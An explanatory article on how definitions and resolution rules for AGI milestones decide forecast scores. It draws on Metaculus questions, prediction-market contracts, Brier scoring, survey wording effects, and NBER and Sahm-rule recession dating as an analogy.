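# How definitions of AGI milestones decide who scores well on AI forecasts

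## How a forecast is scored and who decides what happened

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, company heads and hobbyists have long forecast when it will arrive. They also forecast the arrival of transformative AI, whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and of the first systems to cross a dangerous capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of skill in something like cyberattack or biology at which a developer's safety policy or a law requires added safeguards. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain can check the gauge the next morning, but there is no single test for AGI that everyone accepts. Someone therefore has to decide whether AGI has arrived before anyone can score a forecast of it.

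### From a claim to a score

Nobody can mark the claim "AGI by 2027" right or wrong as it stands. A forecasting platform first turns it into a question with a deadline and resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it. The platform then assigns a resolver, the person, body or procedure that applies those criteria. Nobody can compute a score until the resolver declares an outcome.

Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from thousands of volunteers and keeps their track records, likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters who take part accept the method that will decide their scores. Only its administrators can resolve public questions. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers should leave the resolver little discretion, name a reliable published source, and specify what happens if that source disappears.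 The guidelines also include a test from Philip Tetlock, the political scientist known for his forecasting tournaments: a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could tell definitively whether the event happened. "AGI by 2027" fails this test because even a clairvoyant who had watched every AI system of 2027 at work would have to ask what "AGI" meant.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, work the same way, but with money. Winning positions pay a fixed sum and losing ones become worthless, so a mistaken ruling pays the wrong people, as *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), a study of the market Polymarket, the result depends on a contract's named sources, end dates, edge cases and later clarifications, not its headline.

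The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. Suppose forecaster A gives "AGI by 2027" an 80% chance and forecaster B gives it 20%. If the resolver decides that AGI arrived by then, A scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and B scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the resolver decides it didn't, the scores swap, even though the AI systems of 2027 could be the same in both cases.

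The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, in which your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome. Someone who believes 70% and states *p* then expects a score of 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 100%, so they do best by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 70%. Statisticians call such a rule proper. It rewards an honest probability that the question will resolve yes, though.

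One ruling can matter a good deal. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI models forecast 1,499 questions, with average Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5, a gap of 0.015. If A and B had each answered a hundred questions, reversing the ruling on the AGI question alone would shift the gap between their averages by 0.012. A hundred is a generous assumption, and with fewer questions the shift would be larger. The paper notes that telling a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60% takes outcomes on many questions, but AGI can arrive only once.

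### Rules, committees and mixtures

A mechanical rule is a set of criteria that anyone can apply to published data and get the same answer, such as a score above a stated number on a named test. In committee judgement, named people weigh the evidence and may disagree.

In practice, resolving a question with a mechanical rule and a ten-year horizon often depends on human judgment as well. Metaculus prefers tight criteria, but for questions it thinks could be among its most important 1%, it may use a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the outcome. Even on ordinary questions, Metaculus administrators will look for a functionally equivalent source if the original goes defunct or they judge it inadequate, unless the criteria forbid it.

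Precise wording can also hide a judgement. Kalshi, a US prediction market, listed a contract titled "What will be the top AI model this month?" Its rule specified the model (a version of Claude Opus 4.6), the date (April 30, 2026) and the time (10:00 AM Eastern), but not the leaderboard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tested AI forecasters on market questions, dropped the contract because leaderboards can disagree on a given day, so the answer would depend on which one the operator chose.

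Even clear criteria need to be applied with some care. Bosse and colleagues resolved their questions with three copies of an AI agent that searched the web, plus a fourth agent to break ties. The questions covered ordinary topics such as court filings and hurricanes, and had already been filtered for ambiguity. The three copies still gave conflicting answers on 131 of the 1,499 questions. An expert forecaster checked a random hundred of the automated rulings by hand and found four wrong.

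### How a question goes wrong

A missed event occurs when the thing a question is about happens but the question's criteria are not met. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Gil gives the example of a contract on the old betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a test missile. North Korea launched one, but the contract's only accepted source, the US Department of Defense, declined to confirm the details on security grounds, so the contract paid out as a no. Gil does not think the rule was foolish, because Pentagon statements normally track launches. The same could happen with an AI forecast if a laboratory builds the kind of system the question describes, keeps it in-house, and never submits it to the test the question names.

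Spurious resolution is the opposite failure, in which the criteria are met but the event the question was meant to capture has not happened. Traders sometimes cause this deliberately. Polymarket once ran a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. It subtracted the account's total at the start from its total at the end, so every deletion lowered the count. Someone went to his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He did, and several traders made over $10,000 each, but the market failed if its purpose was to predict how much he tweets.

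The third possible result is annulment, in which the question is withdrawn and nobody receives a score. Metaculus resolves such a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are too unclear, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. The second can happen because an unstated assumption proved false, or because the question could not realistically resolve as a no. "Will a laboratory have secretly built AGI by 2027?" has the latter defect, because a leak could settle it as a yes but it is hard to see what would settle it as a no. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%, compared with roughly 4% for their own machine-written questions.

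Annulling a question may disadvantage some forecasters. Questions break when the world departs from what their writers assumed, and a forecaster who expected AI to upend things was predicting such a departure. She can be right and get no credit. Markets handle unclear outcomes differently. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* lists a 50–50 result among the possible endings of a Polymarket contract. Under that result, a trader who paid 10 cents for a "yes" that would have been worth a dollar gets 50 cents back, and so makes a profit even though nobody could confirm the event.

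Most questions are settled without a dispute. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed Polymarket markets, under 1% of those settled through the site's usual outside system. But most markets concern things like match results and prices, and there is little reason to expect disputes to be as rare when people disagree about what a question's central word means.

Tightening the criteria does not remove the problem. Metaculus favors it on grounds of fairness, because when two careful people read the same text in different but reasonable ways, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. But a participant in the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that every added detail raises the chance of a serious mismatch between the headline question and the procedure that settles it. Gil sees a tradeoff. A trusted arbiter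 with some discretion can follow a question's intent when the wording no longer matches it, which an unambiguous rule would not allow, but forecasters must then guess what the arbiter will think.

### Forecasting the resolver

They have to guess at the rule's behaviour as well. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the deadline at 70%. She has read the criteria and thinks that, if AGI arrives, there is a 50% chance they will register it. If AGI does not arrive, she allows a 5% chance of spurious resolution. Her probability that the question resolves yes is then

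(0.70 × 0.50) + (0.30 × 0.05) = 0.35 + 0.015 = 0.365

The right forecast for the question is 36.5%, even though she thinks AGI is more likely than not. Entering 36.5% gives her an expected Brier score of 0.232. If she enters 70%, which reflects her view of AI rather than her view of the question, her expected score worsens to 0.344.

A colleague who gives AGI itself a 36.5% chance and trusts the criteria completely will publish the same number. Readers can't tell from that number alone that one forecaster expects AGI and the other does not.

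*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a real-money market on whether U.S. forces would enter Iran. After a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter, traders broadly agreed that the operation did not count as "entering", and the price of a yes fell almost to zero. The resolver, a system called the UMA Optimistic Oracle that accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it, then ruled yes. A standard statistical test of trading skill labels the people who bought "no" as unskilled losers, although they had followed the public facts and misjudged only how the resolver would interpret "entering". According to the paper, no known diagnostic distinguishes this kind of mistake from a mistake about the facts. The Brier score cannot distinguish them either.

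### What would count as AGI

How often criteria fail to capture a milestone depends on how the milestone is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions in use. Forecasts mostly use four of them. The wording below for one of the four, high-level machine intelligence, comes from the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), and the cognitive-profile wording comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025).

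| Definition | The condition | What would and would not count |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility is enough, so machines that nobody has put to work would count. Physical tasks are included, and one stubborn task blocks it. |
| Economic task completion | Systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level | A system with large gaps could count. Much hangs on which tasks are on the list and what "most" means. |
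| Transformative AI | AI causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, often read as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth | Only effects count. A brilliant system locked in a laboratory would not. |
| Cognitive profile | A system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across core mental abilities | Psychological-style tests decide it. Job skills and physical dexterity do not enter. |

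The cognitive profile comes closest to a numerical score. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, score each out of 10, and define AGI as a total of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. On this definition, a system that kept scoring zero for memory storage could never be AGI, however many jobs it took over. Hendrycks and colleagues state explicitly that they are not trying to predict automation. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities that a system should match.

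Three definitions that usually share the initials HLMI set different thresholds, so the label is a poor guide to what a machine must do to meet them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, defined "human-level machine intelligence" as doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom, which Sarma and colleagues quote, required a machine to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Grace and colleagues require machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than humans.

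The same AI system can meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the popular claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the psychometric definition or one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. There was too little evidence on jobs to reach a verdict under the economic definition. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are tentative. The differences between them are harder to dismiss because they come from what each definition measures.

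Forecasts can also differ in which stage of AI progress they date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside a company, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably changes society. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. AI may well move faster, but a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. Forecasters who want a target they can score tend to narrow it further. For instance, the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone covers only software engineering, and the criteria of Metaculus's AGI questions are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Sarma and colleagues suspect that such narrowing makes forecasts on prediction platforms earlier than those in expert surveys.

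### One event, two dates

Wording can move a forecast even when the event is nearly the same on paper. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" would be, meaning that for every occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job. The date for full automation of labor should therefore be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence, or only slightly later.

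The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Earlier surveys also showed a gap. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. In the 2016 survey, the first of the series, the date for tasks was 2061, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported full automation of labor as 122 years away.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The occupation question followed several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and picturing a surgeon may make people cautious. Only in the task question were respondents told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast adoption even though the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption". Even Sarma and colleagues, in a chapter-length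 effort to clarify definitions and forecasts, describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment.

Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents gave the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's even-odds date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34.

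Suppose machines reach both milestones in 2060, as they should if the two are really one event. The profession's forecast for tasks would then be 13 years too early and its forecast for occupations 56 years too late, so anyone could make AI researchers look more or less accurate by choosing which forecast to cite. One remedy is to pool the questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and estimates that the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling produces a single distribution but doesn't settle which question the experts thought they were answering.

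The 2023 answers are out of date as a guide to opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer panel survey, from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrives, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 80% and 2047.

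That second 2047 is not comparable with the 2047 of the 2023 survey. The newer definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher price, so in most respects it is easier to meet. The newer date also assumes that AGI arrives at some point. An 80% chance that it ever does, with half of that chance falling by 2050, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% only in 2065, so the unconditional probability reaches 50% somewhere between those years. This estimate is rough because medians from different questions do not strictly multiply. The event being forecast also differs, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel's members will agree that AGI exists. Its respondents were therefore forecasting a future vote of their own panel.

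## Recession dating by committee and by rule

A panel that votes on whether AGI exists would be new, but economists have long relied on one for recessions, which are also loosely defined. A recession is, roughly, a broad fall in a country's output, income and employment. A committee of academic economists has dated recessions in the United States since 1978, while journalists, traders and officials have applied mechanical rules. The two methods have disagreed several times, and when they do, a forecaster's score depends on which one the question writer picked.

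### How the committee works

The committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit. No statute defines a recession and the federal government does not declare one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. The NBER's dates have therefore become the standard ones.

The NBER's dating committee had eight members when CNN published *Who decides if the US is in a recession?* Members have no fixed terms, and they meet in private with no set schedule. The NBER's president appoints them after consulting the chairs of the committee and of the NBER's board, according to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*. Jeffrey Frankel, a former member, told Financial Advisor that years can pass without a meeting during a long expansion. Robert Hall, the first chair, held the post for 46 years,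 until Valerie Ramey succeeded him in 2024.

The committee identifies the month when economic activity peaked and the month when it reached its lowest point, the trough, and the recession is the period between them. To qualify as a recession, a decline must be significant, spread across the economy and last more than a few months. The committee calls these criteria depth, diffusion and duration, and an extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weak reading on another.

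The committee's members rely mostly on six monthly series: personal income (after inflation and without government transfers), payroll employment, employment as measured by a survey of households, consumer spending, manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. In recent decades they have put the most weight on income and payrolls, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, but they use no fixed weights. For the quarterly dates they also use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, and gross domestic income, which measures the same total by adding up the income earned from producing it.

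The committee waits until it is confident that a recession has begun, and until the statistical agencies have made their routine revisions. The wait can be long:

| Turning point | Announcement | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, December 2007 | December 1, 2008 | 12 months |
| Trough, June 2009 | September 20, 2010 | 15 months |
| Peak, February 2020 | June 8, 2020 | 4 months |
| Trough, April 2020 | July 19, 2021 | 15 months |

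Over the six recessions since 1980, the committee announced peaks an average of about 7 months after they occurred, and troughs about 15 months after. In 1991 and 2020, the economy had already passed its trough when the committee announced that a recession had started. The wait gives forecasters a stable answer. The committee has not changed a date since its creation in 1978, though NBER says it would if it found one to be wrong.

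The committee never announces that there was no recession, so its silence could mean that none occurred or that the members are still waiting for data. A forecasting question based on the committee's announcements therefore needs a deadline after which silence counts as a no. If the deadline is too early, a recession may be scored as a no because the committee hasn't announced it yet, but setting it later to reduce that risk leaves forecasters without a score for a year or more.

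### Two mechanical rules

The best-known alternative is to declare a recession when real GDP (GDP adjusted for inflation) falls for two quarters in a row. Anyone can apply this rule to figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that publishes GDP. The committee rejects it because it relies on one measure, does not factor in how deep the fall is, and cannot date a recession to the month.

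The rule has also missed recessions. During the 2001 recession, GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters. When the committee announced on December 1, 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier, the downturn still did not meet the rule, as The Washington Times (2008) reported. By then payrolls had fallen every month since the peak, including by nearly 1.2 million jobs in the first ten months of 2008.

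The economist Claudia Sahm devised a faster rule in 2019, as a trigger for government stimulus payments. It uses only the unemployment rate. Let *u*ₜ be the rate in month *t*, and let *U*ₜ be its three-month average:

*U*ₜ = (*u*ₜ + *u*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ₋₂) / 3

Sahm reading = *U*ₜ − min(*U*ₜ₋₁, …, *U*ₜ₋₁₂)

The reading is the gap between the current average and the lowest average of the previous 12 months. A gap of 0.50 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession, according to Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

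For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* lists unemployment rates of 3.5%, 4.4% and 14.8% for February, March and April 2020, an average of 7.57%. The lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months was 3.57%, so the reading for April was 4.00, eight times the threshold and up from 0.27 in March.

The Sahm rule signaled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also signaled one in November 1976, with no recession then or soon after, and its signals in 1959 and 1969 came early. The half-point threshold comes from a pattern Sahm found in a small number of past recessions, not from economic theory, and the pattern could fail.

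Mechanical rules also depend on complete data. There is no US unemployment rate for October 2025 because government funding lapsed that autumn, and FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows a dot in its place. Three of the three-month averages in the Sahm formula include that month. Anyone computing them has to decide whether to skip the missing month or fill it in, because the rule's published definition does not cover this case.

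### Where the methods parted

All three methods identified a recession in 2020, but at different times. The Sahm rule did so first, in early May, when the unemployment rate that triggered it came out. The committee announced the recession on June 8. The two-quarter rule came last, because second-quarter GDP did not come out until the end of July.

The committee had to stretch its own definition to call the 2020 downturn a recession. The definition requires a decline lasting "more than a few" months, but the economy fell for only two, from February to April. The members decided that the drop was so deep and widespread that its length did not matter. They also used new claims for unemployment insurance, which they normally give little weight. The government's monthly job surveys are taken around the 12th, so in March 2020 they missed a collapse later in the month that the claims data captured.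 A fixed rule would not have allowed that substitution. The two-quarter rule worked partly by luck, because the fall straddled the end of a quarter. A fall and rebound of the same size within a single quarter might have produced only one negative figure.

In 2022 the methods produced different results. GDP shrank in the first quarter, and on July 28 the government reported that it had shrunk in the second as well, which met the two-quarter rule for a recession. The Sahm reading was about zero because unemployment was low and steady, and the committee did not announce a recession.

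Two years later, a data revision reversed the two-quarter rule's result. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) raised annualized growth for the second quarter of 2022 from −0.6% to +0.3%. It was the only one of the 20 quarters from 2019 to 2023 whose direction changed. The average revision was 0.3 percentage points, but the rule's threshold is zero, and the original estimate for that quarter was close enough to it for a 0.9-point revision to change the result. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the recession "a statistical illusion".

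The Sahm rule signaled a recession in July 2024, when unemployment reached 4.3% and the rule's reading rose to 0.53. Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm herself did not believe the country was in a recession. GDP had grown in both of the previous quarters, and employers were still adding jobs. About a third of the increase in unemployment over the past year came from people entering or re-entering the labor force, who raise the rate without anyone losing a job.

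She appears to have been right. In October 2025, 15 months after the signal, the NBER still listed February 2020 as the latest peak, and the committee has never taken more than 12 months to announce one. In forecasting terms, the signal was a spurious resolution. The government has since lowered the July rate to 4.2%, which makes the revised reading exactly 0.50. A contract that required a reading "above 0.50" for July would have resolved yes on the original data but no on the revised data. The revised reading for August was 0.57, so the revision would not have changed the outcome of the same contract with a later deadline.

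Suppose one forecaster had said there was a 70% chance of a recession in the first half of 2022, and another had said 10%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would have been:

| Method of settlement | Recession? | Score for 70% | Score for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-quarter rule, figures of July 2022 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Two-quarter rule, figures of September 2024 | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
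| Sahm rule | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| NBER committee, silence counted as a no | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 70% scores well only under the two-quarter rule, and only with the figures available at the time. The Sahm rule is the favorable one for a recession by the summer of 2024, with a 70% forecast scoring 0.09 under it and 0.49 under the two-quarter rule.

### What the markets chose

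Prediction markets mostly use the two-quarter rule. Kalshi's contract on a recession in 2027 pays out if GDP shrinks for two consecutive quarters between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027, according to the terms in Robinhood's *Recession in 2027*. The contract uses the advance estimate for each quarter, which is the first figure the government publishes. The NBER committee has no part in settling Kalshi's recession contracts, although their code contains the letters NBER.

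Contracts that use the same rule can still use different estimates. Kalshi's earlier terms used the most recent estimate for each quarter at the time of settlement. If the first estimate for a quarter is +0.2%, the government then revises it to −0.1%, and the first estimate for the next quarter is −0.5%, the earlier terms would give a yes and the 2027 terms a no. According to Interactive Brokers (2026), a rival contract on the exchange ForecastEx settles only after the final readings are published. None of these contracts would reopen a settled market two years later, so a contract on the first half of 2022 could have paid out for a recession that revisions have since removed from the data.

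Kalshi has also changed what it means by a recession. Its first contract, "Will there be a recession?", paid out if GDP fell in any one of four quarters, according to Kalshi's *Rule 40.2 New Contract Submission* (2021). The fall in the first quarter of 2022 would have been enough.

Polymarket's 2026 contract, which the market explorer Struct reproduces, pays out on either two negative quarters or an announcement by the NBER committee. The announcement must come by the time the government publishes its first GDP estimate for the end of 2026, which should be in late January 2027. Econbrowser's *Betting on Recession 2026* found Polymarket and Kalshi almost level, at 32% and 31.6%, although a second way to win should make a yes more likely on Polymarket. The committee's slowness probably explains much of this. For a peak after September 2026 to count, the committee would have to announce it faster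 than it has announced any previous peak.

A market that depended on the committee alone would be easier to exploit. According to Solflare's *Recession this year?*, Kalshi bars trading by employees of the agency that supplies its data and by anyone else with material inside information. The committee's members would know even more than agency staff, since they choose both the verdict and the day they announce it.

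### The dispute of 2022

The choice of method became a political fight in July 2022. A week before the second negative GDP growth figure came out, the White House post *How Do Economists Determine Whether the Economy Is in a Recession?* (2022) argued that two falling quarters are not the official definition. It cited the committee's criteria and the Sahm reading, and attributed the first-quarter fall to inventories and trade. The country had added 1.1 million jobs in the second quarter.

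Critics accused the administration of changing the definition of a recession to suit itself before the midterm elections. Republicans on the House Ways and Means Committee called it a "recession rebrand". PolitiFact (2022) rated the accusation false, because the dating committee's broader definition was well established and the White House had described it accurately. The critics did have a point, though, because the two-quarter definition was also in common use. Econlib's *Is there an official definition?* (2022) quotes a newspaper column noting that a well-known textbook by Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus defines a recession as at least two quarters of falling GDP. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called this "a common definition" in a television interview quoted by Poynter (2022), before insisting that the country was not in a recession.

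Several things protected the committee from political attack. The administration does not appoint the committee's members, and they had published their criteria long before anyone knew which party would benefit. They also had no deadline, so they could stay silent, and critics mainly attacked the White House. If a law had required a verdict on July 29, they would have had to rule in the middle of the argument, using a GDP figure that later turned out to have the wrong sign.

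The same features also exposed the committee to misuse and criticism. Its silence allowed officials to predict its verdict and invoke its authority before it had ruled. Because it publishes no weights, outsiders could not check by working out the answer themselves. CNN drew attention to how little the public knew about the members, who were all White and made their decisions in private. A committee judging whether AGI had arrived would face similar complaints, probably with more money at stake, and it could not point to decades of unchanged dates in its defense.

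### Economic growth as a test for transformative AI

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, so GDP is an obvious way to test for it. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, quotes its researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year. An official agency publishes GDP figures for the United States, so a growth threshold looks like a rule that could be applied mechanically and without dispute.

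A bet from August 2026 sets a lower threshold. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% in a single year, measured against its previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists their stake as $60,000 against $240,000, so they can expect to profit if they put their chance of winning above 20%.

Two delays affect this threshold. The first GDP estimate for the last quarter of 2033 should appear in January 2034, a short wait by the NBER's standards. The longer delay is the time growth takes to accumulate. If AI sets off a boom in July 2033 and output per person starts growing at 20% a year, it will have risen by less than 10% by the end of December, and the people who foresaw the boom will lose. AGI could also arrive well before any boom. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*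 (2021), 63 forecasters gave a median of four years between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above its previous record, with a quarter of the probability beyond about 15 years.

Revisions should matter less here than they do for recessions. The 2024 update changed annual US growth by at most 0.6 percentage points for any year from 2019 to 2023. A revision can easily turn growth of −0.6% positive, but it will not turn 3% into 15%. Revisions would decide the outcome only if growth landed close to 15%, say at 14.8%. The parties would then need to have agreed on which estimate counts, since a revision as late as the one to the second quarter of 2022 would not arrive until 2036. Past revisions may also be a poor guide to the size of revisions in a year of explosive growth, because statisticians would have to put prices on many products that did not exist a year earlier, and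 real growth depends on those prices.

Growth from other causes, such as recovery from a slump, is a bigger problem. If output falls by 15% and then returns to where it was, the recovery year shows growth of 17.6% although the economy is no larger than before the slump. The bet avoids this problem by comparing output with its previous peak. For example, US GDP fell by 2.2% in 2020 and rose by 6.1% in 2021, but in 2021 it was only about 3.8% above its 2019 level.

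Comparing output with its previous peak does not exclude wartime growth. Official figures put US growth above 17% in both 1941 and 1942, as the country mobilized for the Second World War, and output was already at a record before the surge. The bet's headline condition depends only on the growth figure, not its cause, so those years would have counted as explosive growth.

One remedy is to require that AI be the cause. The prediction-market question *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* does this. Under an attached note, whoever settles the question should wait for "reasonable attribution analysis" from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, or for a consensus among economists. This would exclude a war boom, but it also replaces a mechanical rule with the kind of judgement a committee makes, without appointing a committee or setting a date by which economists must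 agree.

A growth threshold can also miss AI that has already changed the economy a great deal. In an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, world output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Most people would call that transformative, but US growth at the same rate would be too low to win the bet. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also count more growth caused by wars and recoveries.

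The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in a bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins if world output in some year is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan decides whether either condition is plausibly true. This protects the bet against official statistics that fail to keep up with the economy, but Caplan would have to pay if he decided that Karnofsky had won.

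## The two Metaculus questions on general AI

Economic growth reflects AI progress only after AI has changed the economy. Two long-running Metaculus questions on general AI instead use direct tests of AI systems. Each question has four tests, and forecasters predict when a single AI system will first pass all of them. About 1,800 people have forecast on one question and 1,900 on the other, and commentators often quote the resulting dates as the crowd's forecast for AGI.

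Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on Metaculus in January 2020. Metaculus added a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), that August. Forecasters usually call them the weak and the strong question. The weak question's tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strong question only requires that "at least some humans" can complete its tests, according to the copy of its criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

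| Question | Test | What the system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest has ended; a model has passed a shorter test |
| Weak | Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set, such as WinoGrande | Almost certainly within reach |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on a full exam from about 2015–2020, working from page images, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score reached; training condition unverified |
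| Weak | Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game, from the screen alone, after less than 100 hours of play | No known pass by a general system |
| Strong | Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio | No known attempt |
| Strong | Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions | No known attempt |
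| Strong | MMLU | Average at least 90% across the subjects of this multiple-choice exam | Met |
| Strong | APPS | Solve at least 90% of its interview-level programming problems at the first try | Probably within reach; laboratories seldom report it |

### The weak question's tests

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest for chatbots, with a silver medal for the first program that judges could not distinguish from a human in text. No program won the medal, and the contest last ran in 2019, so a resolver has to decide whether some other test is of the same type.

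The obvious candidate for a passed Turing test is a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine side by side, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counts the test as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Others are less sure that any model has passed. In an online thread, the user intenex was ready to call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra AGI if it was as good as it looked. One person replied that the model still had to pass the Turing test, and another answered that language models had been passing it since about GPT-4.5.

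A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. Mollick credits GPT-3 with passing this test, which is too generous if the test is WinoGrande. OpenAI's papers reported scores of 77.7% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below the required 90%. The best models of late 2026 would very likely pass, but laboratories now seldom publish WinoGrande scores, so someone might have to run the test again to confirm it.

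The SAT test requires that a system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, a condition the usual tallies omit. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, which OpenAI put at the 89th percentile, well above the required 75th. But companies train large language models on much of the public web, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and they rarely disclose what they used. Read strictly, the condition might disqualify every leading model.

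The remaining task is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground maze, collects keys and dies at almost any mistake. Points are scarce, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little sign of whether it is doing well. Specialized programs have beaten the game, but only after far more than 100 hours of play, and they could do none of the other tasks.

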